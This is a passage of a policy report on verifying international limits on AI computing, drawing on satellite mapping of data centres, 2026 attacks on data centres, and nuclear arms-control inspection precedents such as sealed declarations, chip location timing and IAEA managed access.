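The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually hear of a site from the news or a company announcement and then look for it in satellite images. They look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

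Permit applications and public announcements also disclose much about data centres. An operator in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may give the address, the owner, the number of buildings planned and the capacity of each generator. Grid operators announce large new customers, and companies sometimes publish a data centre's power capacity or number of chips.

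The researchers can also estimate how much computing goes on inside, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the cooling has to remove. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. Engineers allow 3 gallons a minute for each "ton" of cooling, and a ton removes 4,396 watts, so

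144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI expects its estimate of the power of a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. For a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts and computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That margin gives a range of 121 to 238 megawatts, or roughly 58,000 to 113,000 H100s if computing power is proportional to electrical power. If a treaty capped the site at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, nobody could tell from outside whether Huawei was complying. Inspectors would need to go in and count the chips, even though the site's address is public.

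Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that began with 13 of the largest American sites. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), up from about 15% a year earlier. Epoch AI is a small organisation that works mostly from public material and concentrates on big sites, so the remaining capacity isn't necessarily hard to find. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a private model that also uses satellite images. Governments with their own spy satellites can presumably do better than either Epoch AI or SemiAnalysis.

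### What a full list would add

Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant share of AI computing. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, a 50-megawatt site could run 50,000 H100s, and a fifth of them could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

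A shared data centre may be easy to identify even when its users are not publicly known. AI developers rent chips from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, which often keep the arrangements for a particular site secret. A declaration that named the users would therefore reveal confidential information as well as the site's address.

Military sites are the hardest case. Operators in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centres in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Satellite images of an underground site may show a road and a ventilation shaft without revealing what they serve.

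A complete list would also be more useful to an attacker than its entries would be separately. Companies design their networks so that one site can take over when another fails. An attacker that knew every site could work out how many sites, and which ones, it had to hit to exhaust the backups.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

This danger was mostly hypothetical until 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability, as judging this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. AWS had split its UAE region into three zones so that customers' services could keep running if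 one failed, but the strikes knocked out two, and several large banks reported disruption.

Six months later the sites were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Some customers lost their data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a further attack in July, with cruise missiles, on what they called Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain.

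Russia and Ukraine have also attacked each other's data centres during their war. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Mint's *Decoded* reports that in October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres that housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips and belonged to the Russian technology company Yandex, and then hit a data centre that Sberbank was building. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at a site of the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup (NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)).

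Analysts expect this to continue. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker that 2026 would be the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centres became commonplace. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, added that the industry's security standards deal mostly with keeping intruders out, which does nothing against a drone. Both comments appear in a Scientific American article that Interfax-Ukraine published in translation, Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*

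None of these attackers had a treaty declaration to work from. Amazon doesn't usually say how many data centres it has, but Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, pointed out in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that they are massive and hard to hide. Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi, is the best test of secrecy. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the site, with a map and a caption claiming that nothing was hidden from them. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* noted that the site did not appear on Google Maps. The UAE had kept the location out of the news, but Iran knew it before two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site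 lies near an air base that hosts American troops.

The attacks suggest that a host has a lot to lose from declaring a hidden site, because enemies now attack data centres. They are poor evidence that declaring a large, visible site would put it in much more danger. The host also has reason to keep quiet about who uses a site. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain data centre because it ran work for the American military, a claim AWS declined to comment on. A chip cap doesn't require customers' names, so a treaty could leave them off the list.

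Backups limit the damage, but only for some assets. MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and only about one customer in twenty suffered. An AI developer can likewise keep a copy of its weights elsewhere, but it can't keep a hundred thousand spare chips. Russia has had trouble buying advanced chips since 2022, so it will find the Yandex machines hard to replace.

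The attacks may also make inspection harder. The UAE had planned a single AI campus of 26 square kilometres. According to The Straits Times, it now expects to spread most of the project across the country and is considering putting some of it underground, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. If other governments follow, more AI chips will be hidden from satellites. Inspectors will then rely more on hosts to declare their sites, though hosts will be less willing to do so.

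### What nuclear states disclosed

Baker argues that governments have accepted disclosures at least as sensitive as the locations of AI data centres. The historical record supports his claim, though the sites disclosed differed from data centres in important ways.

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material, and the facilities that hold it, to the IAEA. Most have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that requires them to describe every building on those sites. The IAEA must keep the details confidential. Israel and the United States still bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which IAEA inspectors had been visiting, in June 2025. The attackers didn't need Iran's declarations to find the plants, because an Iranian opposition group had publicised Natanz in 2002 and Western intelligence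 services had found Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. But they had arguably learned what was inside from years of inspection reports.

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, gave each other lists of missile bases with map coordinates under the INF Treaty (1987), START (1991) and New START (2010). Each side's satellites had been photographing the other's bases for decades, so the lists mostly confirmed what both already knew. Declarations of the largest AI data centres would also mostly confirm what other countries already know.

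However, a list of bases did not always reveal where the weapons were. Neither side had to say where its submarines were on patrol, and START let mobile missile launchers leave their bases and move within very large deployment areas. In a crisis, the treaty also let either side disperse its mobile missiles, bombers and submarines so that they would survive an attack. Parts of the monitoring, including inspections, would stop until the dispersal ended.

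Such a clause would be less useful for AI data centres. In a crisis, a host could stop sending updates on its chips and move its weights and work to other sites, but it couldn't move the buildings or make their addresses secret again. START also listed missile silos, which can't move either, but silos are made of reinforced concrete, and anyone who attacked one risked nuclear war. Commercial data centres have neither protection, and Iran hit two of them with drones.

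In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the installations covered. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise promise not to attack the data centres on its list. The promise would bind only the parties, so they would still have to keep the list secret from everyone else.

### Handing over a sealed list

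A host can also commit to a full list of sites without letting anyone read it yet. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a method for doing this, developed with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites early in any negotiation, but North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would leave the Americans with a list of targets if the talks collapsed.

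Applied to a host with 40 AI data centres, the method works as follows.

1. The host writes an entry for each site, giving its location and its chips, and adds a long random string, which cryptographers call a salt. Then it hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and hashes those, until a single hash is left. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree.
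3. The host gives the inspecting side only the last hash, which is short enough to write on a slip of paper.
4. To open one entry, the host reveals its text and salt, together with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, six of them for a list of this size. Inspectors recalculate the last hash. If it matches the one on the slip, the entry was on the list from the start and the host hasn't changed it.

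Only the salt keeps the other 39 entries secret. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over North Korea at intervals of one minute of latitude and longitude (just under two kilometres north to south), the precision that existing arms-control agreements use. The grid has only 151,200 points, so without the salt, a laptop could hash them all in moments and match the results to the entries.

The tree also has a place for every grid point, including empty ones, which hides the number of sites. The host can then prove whether a particular point was on its list without revealing anything about the others. An entry can also be layered, so that the host reveals the location first and the inventory only just before a visit.

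Opening entries a few at a time makes for slow checking. Suppose that one of the 40 is false, because the host has declared 10,000 chips at a site that holds 30,000. Inspectors pick five entries at random and visit them. The chance that the false one is among them is

5 ÷ 40 = 12.5%.

Inspectors would have to open 20 entries to have an even chance of catching the false entry. If the host chose the order, it could leave that entry until last. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea would want to begin with sites that were already known or less sensitive. A 12.5% chance of being caught may still deter a cautious host from cheating, since it can't correct the entry afterwards and inspectors will reach it eventually if the agreement lasts.

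Suppose the host has left a 41st site off the list. All 40 entries can be true and every hash will match, but inspectors cannot find the missing site by opening entries, because they are sampling from the host's own list. They need a lead from somewhere else, such as a satellite image, a shipping record or a whistleblower. They can then name the location, and the host has to prove whether it was on the original list. If it wasn't, Philippe and colleagues would require a special inspection. The sealed list stops the host from claiming afterwards that it had declared the site all along.

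Sealing the address of a data centre that Epoch AI has already mapped protects very little, so a host might reasonably declare such sites openly and seal only the rest. But inspectors who want to check a national total, such as a limit on all the chips a country holds, eventually need every entry, so sealing mainly delays disclosure. If the agreement broke down halfway, the host would have kept its most sensitive sites secret, and the inspecting side would never have checked them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments like these with zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a host show that its warheads stay within a treaty's limits while keeping sensitive data about them secret.

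### Asking the chips where they are

In the timed checks that Scher and Thiergart describe, a server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2.5 milliseconds going each way and the chip is no more than

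2.5 × 200 = 500 kilometres

from the server. It is probably closer, because cables don't run straight and the chip takes time to answer. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is, so a host can't make a distant chip look near by slowing its replies. (Radio signals through air travel about half as fast again as light in fibre, so an inspecting side that suspected a radio link would allow 750 kilometres.)

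A 5-millisecond reply to a server would place a chip within about 500 kilometres of it, a circle of about 785,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Texas. If the server were in Singapore, the reply would show that the chip was not in mainland China, but not whether it was in Singapore or Malaysia. Replies to several servers would narrow the area, and a server 20 kilometres away could narrow it to a city. The parties could therefore decide how much to disclose by choosing where to put the servers. An imprecise location keeps the address secret, but inspectors can't use it to check whether the chips are in the building where the host says they are.

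Timed replies can help expose secret data centres, which a host could leave off a sealed list. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to relying on detecting secret sites, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, each of which may be small. If makers had delivered 500,000 chips to a country and only 480,000 replied from there, the host would have to account for the other 20,000. Some would be broken or switched off, and inspectors could ask to see them. This makes a secret site harder to run, because the host would have to explain why its chips were missing. But the method works only for chips that can send timed replies and whose makers keep honest sales records. The host must also be unable to extract a chip's private key, because anyone with the key could put a different device near the server to reply in the chip's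 place.

American interest in verifying where chips are comes from export controls rather than arms control. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. It would require advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location before companies could export them. The requirement would start within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and exporters would have to report chips that ended up in the wrong place. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. That December, Nvidia described monitoring software that could show roughly where its chips were running, partly by timing their communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers would choose whether to install it, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips.

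Neither was designed for a treaty. A smuggler can decline to install optional software, and the bill covers only chips that leave the United States. China would presumably want American chips in the United States to respond to servers that China trusted, and the United States would want the same of the Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

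## How nuclear inspectors were let near secrets

A host that has disclosed its addresses must still decide whom to admit. Baker relies on governments having accepted inspectors near missiles and centrifuges. They did, but they almost always hid something first. The arrangements varied considerably in what governments hid and in how far inspectors could still establish what they needed to know.

### Missiles and warheads

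The first agreements to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons did not allow on-site inspections. The Soviet Union had long seen such inspections as a cover for spying, and it refused them again in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972 with limits on missile launchers and missile defences. Instead, each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. The Soviets later complained about the large shelters that American crews put over missile silos while working on them, and in 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by about half.

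Satellites could do this job because negotiators had chosen to limit launchers, such as silos, which are visible from orbit. Satellites couldn't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. In 1970 the United States had proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, with inspectors on the ground to check. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and over the next decade both countries put thousands of these warheads on missiles whose launchers they had agreed to limit. Both militaries wanted the weapons, so inspection wasn't the only obstacle, but a limit on warheads would have been very hard to check without inspectors.

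By 1987 the Soviet government had changed its mind. The INF Treaty, signed that year, banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk plant, which had assembled the SS-20, was now assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, and the Americans wanted to be sure that no SS-20s left the plant declared as SS-25s. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched the trucks come out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

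The inspectors checked for SS-20s without entering the factory, so the production line stayed secret. Baker describes a fence with sensors or cameras around the site and a few gates for anything large enough to hold a banned missile. At the gates, inspectors measured what came out and X-rayed it when necessary. The treaty also let them look inside eight missile canisters a year. The X-ray machine caused the most trouble, because it could show more than the size of a rocket stage. In March 1990 the Soviet side sent several missiles out without a scan while the two governments argued over how the Americans would operate the machine.

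Watching the gate works for rules about large objects. Inspectors could use it to count the chips entering a data centre, but they would not see a finished model leave, because it travels over a network cable.

Inspectors came closer to secrets at missile bases. Under START I, Baker writes, the host typically escorted them throughout the visit, controlled their travel, supplied some of their equipment and examined the rest. The inspectors could test the equipment against known standards to check whether the host had sabotaged it.

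New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the number of deployed warheads, so inspectors had to count them. The inspectors chose a missile, and the host's crew exposed its front section, with a soft cover over each warhead because a warhead's exact shape can reveal something about its design. If the host had declared four warheads on that missile, the inspectors expected to see four draped shapes. They could use a neutron detector to check any object the host said was not nuclear. The United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections under the treaty before the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

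Covers could work here because the treaty set an upper limit on warheads. Inspectors counted any covered object as a warhead, so a host had no reason to cover a dummy. It could cheat by hiding two warheads under one cover, so each cover had to fit closely. In 2005 the US government complained that Russian covers under START, and the way crews put them on, had sometimes kept inspectors from confirming the number of warheads. If a treaty counted warheads on their way to destruction, a host could gain by covering a dummy, and inspectors would need a device to check what was under the cover.

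### Two hours' notice at the centrifuge halls

Missile treaties mainly protected state secrets. Many of the secrets at uranium enrichment plants belonged to companies competing for customers, so inspections of these plants are a closer precedent for AI developers.

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the kind needed for reactors and bombs. One machine enriches the gas very little, so operators pipe many together into a "cascade". The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending largely on how the pipes connect them. Inspectors therefore need to see the pipes, whereas competitors are more interested in the rotors and bearings inside the machines.

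At first, operators kept inspectors out of enrichment plants altogether. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from PNNL, an American government laboratory, the former IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls that a request to enter the Almelo plant in the Netherlands was refused. Inspectors could work outside the plant, he says, but from there they couldn't give any assurance that the operator had not diverted uranium or enriched it beyond the declared level.

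In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, Western Europe's nuclear inspectorate. Menzel reports in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that they concluded "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the centrifuge halls was the best solution. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards at centrifuge enrichment*, a conference paper, they thought this would meet the IAEA's aims while minimising the risk to sensitive information, and that it should apply equally to all technology holders.

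*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes IAEA visits to centrifuge halls. Inspectors come 4 to 14 times a year and typically ask to be in the hall within two hours of giving notice. They compare what they see with reference photographs, looking for cascades joined end to end or unreported equipment for feeding in or drawing off gas. They may also hold radiation detectors against the main pipes and wipe surfaces for stray particles. The guide says the IAEA "DOES NOT NEED" to check the internal details of the centrifuges. Two hours gives the operator time to cover a sensitive part, but presumably not to return a rearranged cascade to its original layout.

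The IAEA aims to detect within one month if a plant has produced and diverted highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Suppose an operator misuses a plant for a month and inspectors pick their dates at random over the year. The chance that at least one visit falls in that month is

1 − (11/12)⁴ ≈ 29% with 4 visits,
1 − (11/12)¹⁴ ≈ 70% with 14.

Inspectors are more likely to detect the production of highly enriched uranium if they wipe surfaces for samples, because particles can stay in the hall after the operator has put the pipes back. A forbidden AI training run leaves no such particles, so inspectors who arrived a week after it ended would have to rely on records.

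Operators won further concessions. Durst and colleagues note that some countries do not allow these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, and that inspectors seldom get to take gas samples in the halls. An IAEA guide for designers of enrichment plants acknowledges weaknesses in the Hexapartite approach, and says some plants may be able to turn reactor-grade uranium into bomb material faster than the agency once assumed. The newer methods it describes include random inspections at short notice, combined with a "mailbox" in which the operator declares its stocks before it knows whether anyone will check them. The guide says this combination can achieve the same result with fewer days of inspection. An AI developer could make similar advance commitments with hashes.

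### Brazil's panels

Brazil wanted to show inspectors less than other countries did. By 2004 it was preparing to open a plant at Resende with centrifuges that its navy had designed. The IAEA already inspected ten other centrifuge plants (Carnegie Endowment, 2004), but when inspectors came to Resende that spring, they found parts of the equipment hidden. According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil said its machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design by looking at them. Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium going in and coming out, as well as the surrounding area.

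The dispute was partly about the two hours' notice that the Hexapartite countries had accepted. Squassoni and Fite report in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil did not think it could cover the sensitive parts in that time. Brazil was most concerned about the bearings, and said its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings where others had one.

On 19 October three inspectors spent a day at the plant to find out whether they could work under Brazil's restrictions (Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004)). They saw pipes and valves, but panels hid other components. Five weeks later the IAEA accepted Brazil's proposal in principle. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said inspections would be credible and still protect the plant's commercial secrets, according to Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

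Under the apparent compromise described by Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the plant's first module, which had four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The IAEA would add seals and surveillance where uranium gas entered and left the cascades. If inspectors can account for everything that goes in and comes out, they need to see less of what happens in between. The redesigned casings could hide the secret, so nobody would have to put up a panel before each visit. Operators planning new AI data centres could also design them for inspection, which would probably cost less than rebuilding them later.

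IAEA officials were reportedly confident in this arrangement, but others were not. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in Science, warned that the plant could be set up to fuel several nuclear weapons a year and that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. Brazil was also rumoured to be hiding a centrifuge design it had obtained covertly from Germany or Pakistan. If the rumours were true, the panels hid evidence rather than a trade secret, but an inspector looking at the panels couldn't tell. Brazil's claim about efficiency was equally hard to test, because the technology behind it was secret. Nobody appears to have shown since then that Brazil diverted uranium from Resende.

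### Access to any building

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, extends inspectors' access well beyond the centrifuge hall. They may ask to enter any building on a declared nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. In return, the host may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, prevent the spread of weapons knowledge, or maintain safety and security. Under managed access, the host might lock away papers, switch off screens, cover equipment or keep inspectors to a fixed route.

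Under the protocol, these arrangements must not stop inspectors from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A host that refuses access to part of a site must therefore make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way, for instance by letting them take samples nearby. The IAEA's design guide also ranks the protective methods for enrichment plants, and allows covers only where keeping inspectors away from a sensitive spot would not protect it well enough.

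Inspectors and the inspected state can disagree about how much access is enough, as they did over Parchin, an Iranian military site. The IAEA suspected that Iran had carried out explosive tests there for a nuclear weapon. In September 2015, under a separate arrangement, Iranian staff took swipe samples themselves while the agency monitored them by camera. Critics called this self-inspection, but the IAEA said that the samples were authentic. The bigger problem was that Iran had kept inspectors out of the building for more than three years, during which satellite images showed extensive work there. The agency reported that this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

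Powerful states have kept wider exemptions. The United States' protocol includes a national-security exclusion that lets it refuse access altogether. Squassoni and Fite report comments from Brazilians that any Brazilian protocol would have a similar exclusion. An AI agreement with this clause could reassure a defence ministry, but inspectors would be unable to reach a conclusion about the data halls it covered.

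The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, brought similar methods to private industry. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical companies, whose recipes and customer lists have nothing to do with weapons. American chemical firms helped shape the rules and held trial inspections before governments signed the treaty. A company may cover equipment, log off its computers or ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random, and inspectors can set their chemical analyser to report only whether a sample contains a listed chemical. A special commission hears disputes over breaches of confidentiality. However, a US law stops inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, and no member has ever used its right to demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model an AI inspectorate on the body that runs these inspections, partly because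 of how it deals with industry. They want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

### What inspectors may learn and whom they may tell

Covers and screens limit what inspectors see. The legal rules on what they may ask for, keep and repeat come mainly from INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement that the IAEA published in 1972 for states without nuclear weapons. It requires the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs and to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with two main exceptions. It may give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, and it may publish summaries if the Board and the states concerned agree.

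A state can ask the IAEA to read especially sensitive design documents on the state's own premises, as long as the IAEA can see them again later. Durst and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the drawings and photographs stay at the plant in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed, so neither can open it without the other noticing. A state can also draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step and let inspectors measure what crosses it. An AI developer could keep its network plans in a jointly sealed room, though inspectors could still remember what they read there.

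Instruments can record much more detail than inspectors can remember. In newer plants, the IAEA has used a laser scanner to check that a building matches its drawings. Durst and colleagues warn that the scanner's images are sharp enough to capture intricate design details, so somebody has to control how inspectors record and store them.

The Additional Protocol strengthens the rules by requiring the IAEA to maintain a strict system for protecting confidential information, including conditions of employment for its staff and procedures for handling breaches. The preamble to the version published by the UK government (2024) repeats the duty to protect "commercial, technological and industrial secrets". Neither text provides compensation for a company whose secret is disclosed.

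States can also refuse particular inspectors. A host can use this right to keep out suspected spies, but also to get rid of inspectors who are good at their job. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced enrichment inspectors, and the agency protested that this seriously harmed its work.

The largest gap in these rules is the Board, whose 35 members include the United States and other rivals of the states under inspection. For years the IAEA's reports to the Board listed how many centrifuges Iran had installed at Natanz and Fordow, and journalists often had copies within hours. An enemy could therefore learn a lot about a site without anyone at the IAEA breaking a rule. The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide what the inspectors may see, who receives their findings, and how detailed those findings are.

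### Leaks and spying

The IAEA has stated that nobody has substantiated a leak of confidential information from its inspections. This is encouraging, but the agency was describing its own record, and a company might never find out that an inspector had memorised its design. Outsiders can't check much of the history either. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, notes that only very general summaries of the weapons-related inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya are readily available.

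Abdul Qadeer Khan, who committed the best-known theft of centrifuge secrets, was a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, not an inspector. In the 1970s he copied designs used at Almelo and took them to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. When he copied the designs, the plants were still keeping the IAEA out of their centrifuge halls. His theft doesn't prove that inspectors are harmless, but a host comparing risks should count the employees and contractors it already lets in.

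The strongest evidence of spying through inspections comes from Iraq in the 1990s. After the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) looked for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, while the IAEA led the nuclear inspections. UNSCOM depended on experts and equipment lent by governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission as cover, and officials speaking anonymously confirmed much of the story. According to The Washington Post, American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the relay towers of UNSCOM's camera network, and for years it picked up Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. The commission's leaders reportedly did not know about the eavesdropping.

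These reports concern UNSCOM, not the IAEA, so they do not contradict the IAEA's statement. They show how a government can use a monitoring system to eavesdrop, even when, as in this case, the cameras were installed for a legitimate purpose. At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN rather than for their own governments. Iraq, which had stopped cooperating in 1998, did not admit inspectors again until November 2002.

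Cutting inspectors off from intelligence services would protect hosts, but it would make cheating harder to find. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, describes how photographs from intelligence agencies showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the first inspection team left. These turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. The second team tracked the discs to a military camp, where guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. Without the intelligence, the inspectors probably would not have known what to look for.

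Iran's accusations against the IAEA are more recent and harder to assess. On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing the next day. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman told Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that he had made the agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression", according to TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*. He was complaining about a biased report, not a leak. Iranian media also published what they described as captured Israeli documents, which they said showed Grossi working with an Israeli diplomat from 2016, three years before he became director general. Grossi replied on American television that the IAEA report contained nothing new and that nobody could believe it had caused the war.

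The charge of leaking became more explicit in November 2026. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, accused Grossi of passing information to the country's enemies. According to Anadolu Agency's *İran*, Eslami was responding to a threat by Donald Trump to attack another Iranian site. The reports of his remarks contain no evidence for the charge, and the IAEA does not appear to have answered it publicly. The bombing alone doesn't show that anyone at the agency gave the attackers information they couldn't get from the Board's reports and their own spies.

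The accusations matter even if they are false, because a host that believes inspections help its enemies choose targets may stop them. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. By the end of that month, the IAEA had warned in a letter (2025) that it was overdue in checking Iran's highly enriched uranium, which it aims to do monthly. Nearly a year later, Iran was still describing access to its nuclear sites as "blocked", according to Europa Press' *Irán.- Irán asegura que el acceso a instalaciones nucleares para la OIEA* (2026).

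### What the early inspections missed

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. Thorne writes that they saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, in areas covering little more than a quarter of the site. A former official interviewed in PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK* remembers hundreds of buildings behind an earth bank more than 30 metres high, and says that every part of Iraq's weapons programme began there. The Washington Institute quotes Perricos, who led the first team after the war, as saying that inspectors had never been in the area where Iraq did most of its secret development.

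Routine inspections under INFCIRC/153 did not cover these buildings because inspectors visited only agreed points in declared facilities. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan had pressed for this limit when they negotiated the agreement, partly to protect their companies' secrets and keep their plants running smoothly. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had little information to justify one.

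After the war, Iraq admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported. It had been building machines to enrich uranium at Tarmiya, which it had declared as a transformer factory. The first inspectors to visit Tarmiya found the buildings stripped, but noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than a transformer factory would. Iraq had also secretly made six grams of plutonium. According to an IAEA conference record from 1991, some of that work took place in safeguarded facilities. Six grams is less than a thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the agency associates with a bomb, so the agency's measurements were unlikely to detect it. But the plutonium work shows that Iraq could use a declared building for forbidden work between visits.

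Respect for secrets was only partly to blame for this. Free access at Tuwaitha might have exposed the laboratories there, but it would not have led inspectors to Tarmiya, and national intelligence agencies had also missed much of the programme. Still, the limit on access did more damage than the covers over New START's warheads or the panels at Resende. A cover hides part of an object that inspectors already know about, and they can count the object or measure what goes in and out. When a whole building is off limits, they have only the host's word for what is inside. An AI developer can cover the labels on its racks and still let inspectors count the chips, but if it closes a hall, it will have to account for the hall's power and network traffic in some other way.

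The Additional Protocol was a response to Iraq. Baker found no known major failure where it applied alongside the older agreement, though some failures may have gone undetected. The protocol is voluntary. Iran has applied it for limited periods but never ratified it. Brazil had not signed it when Resende opened, and in 2004 one of its diplomats argued that an open democracy with a good record did not need the extra inspections.

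## What inspectors and their equipment could learn inside an AI data centre

Inspectors at AI data centres would probably work as nuclear inspectors do, with an escort, an agreed route and a short list of questions. How much they could learn would depend on whether they only looked at the machines, connected devices to them or left equipment behind.

### An escorted visit

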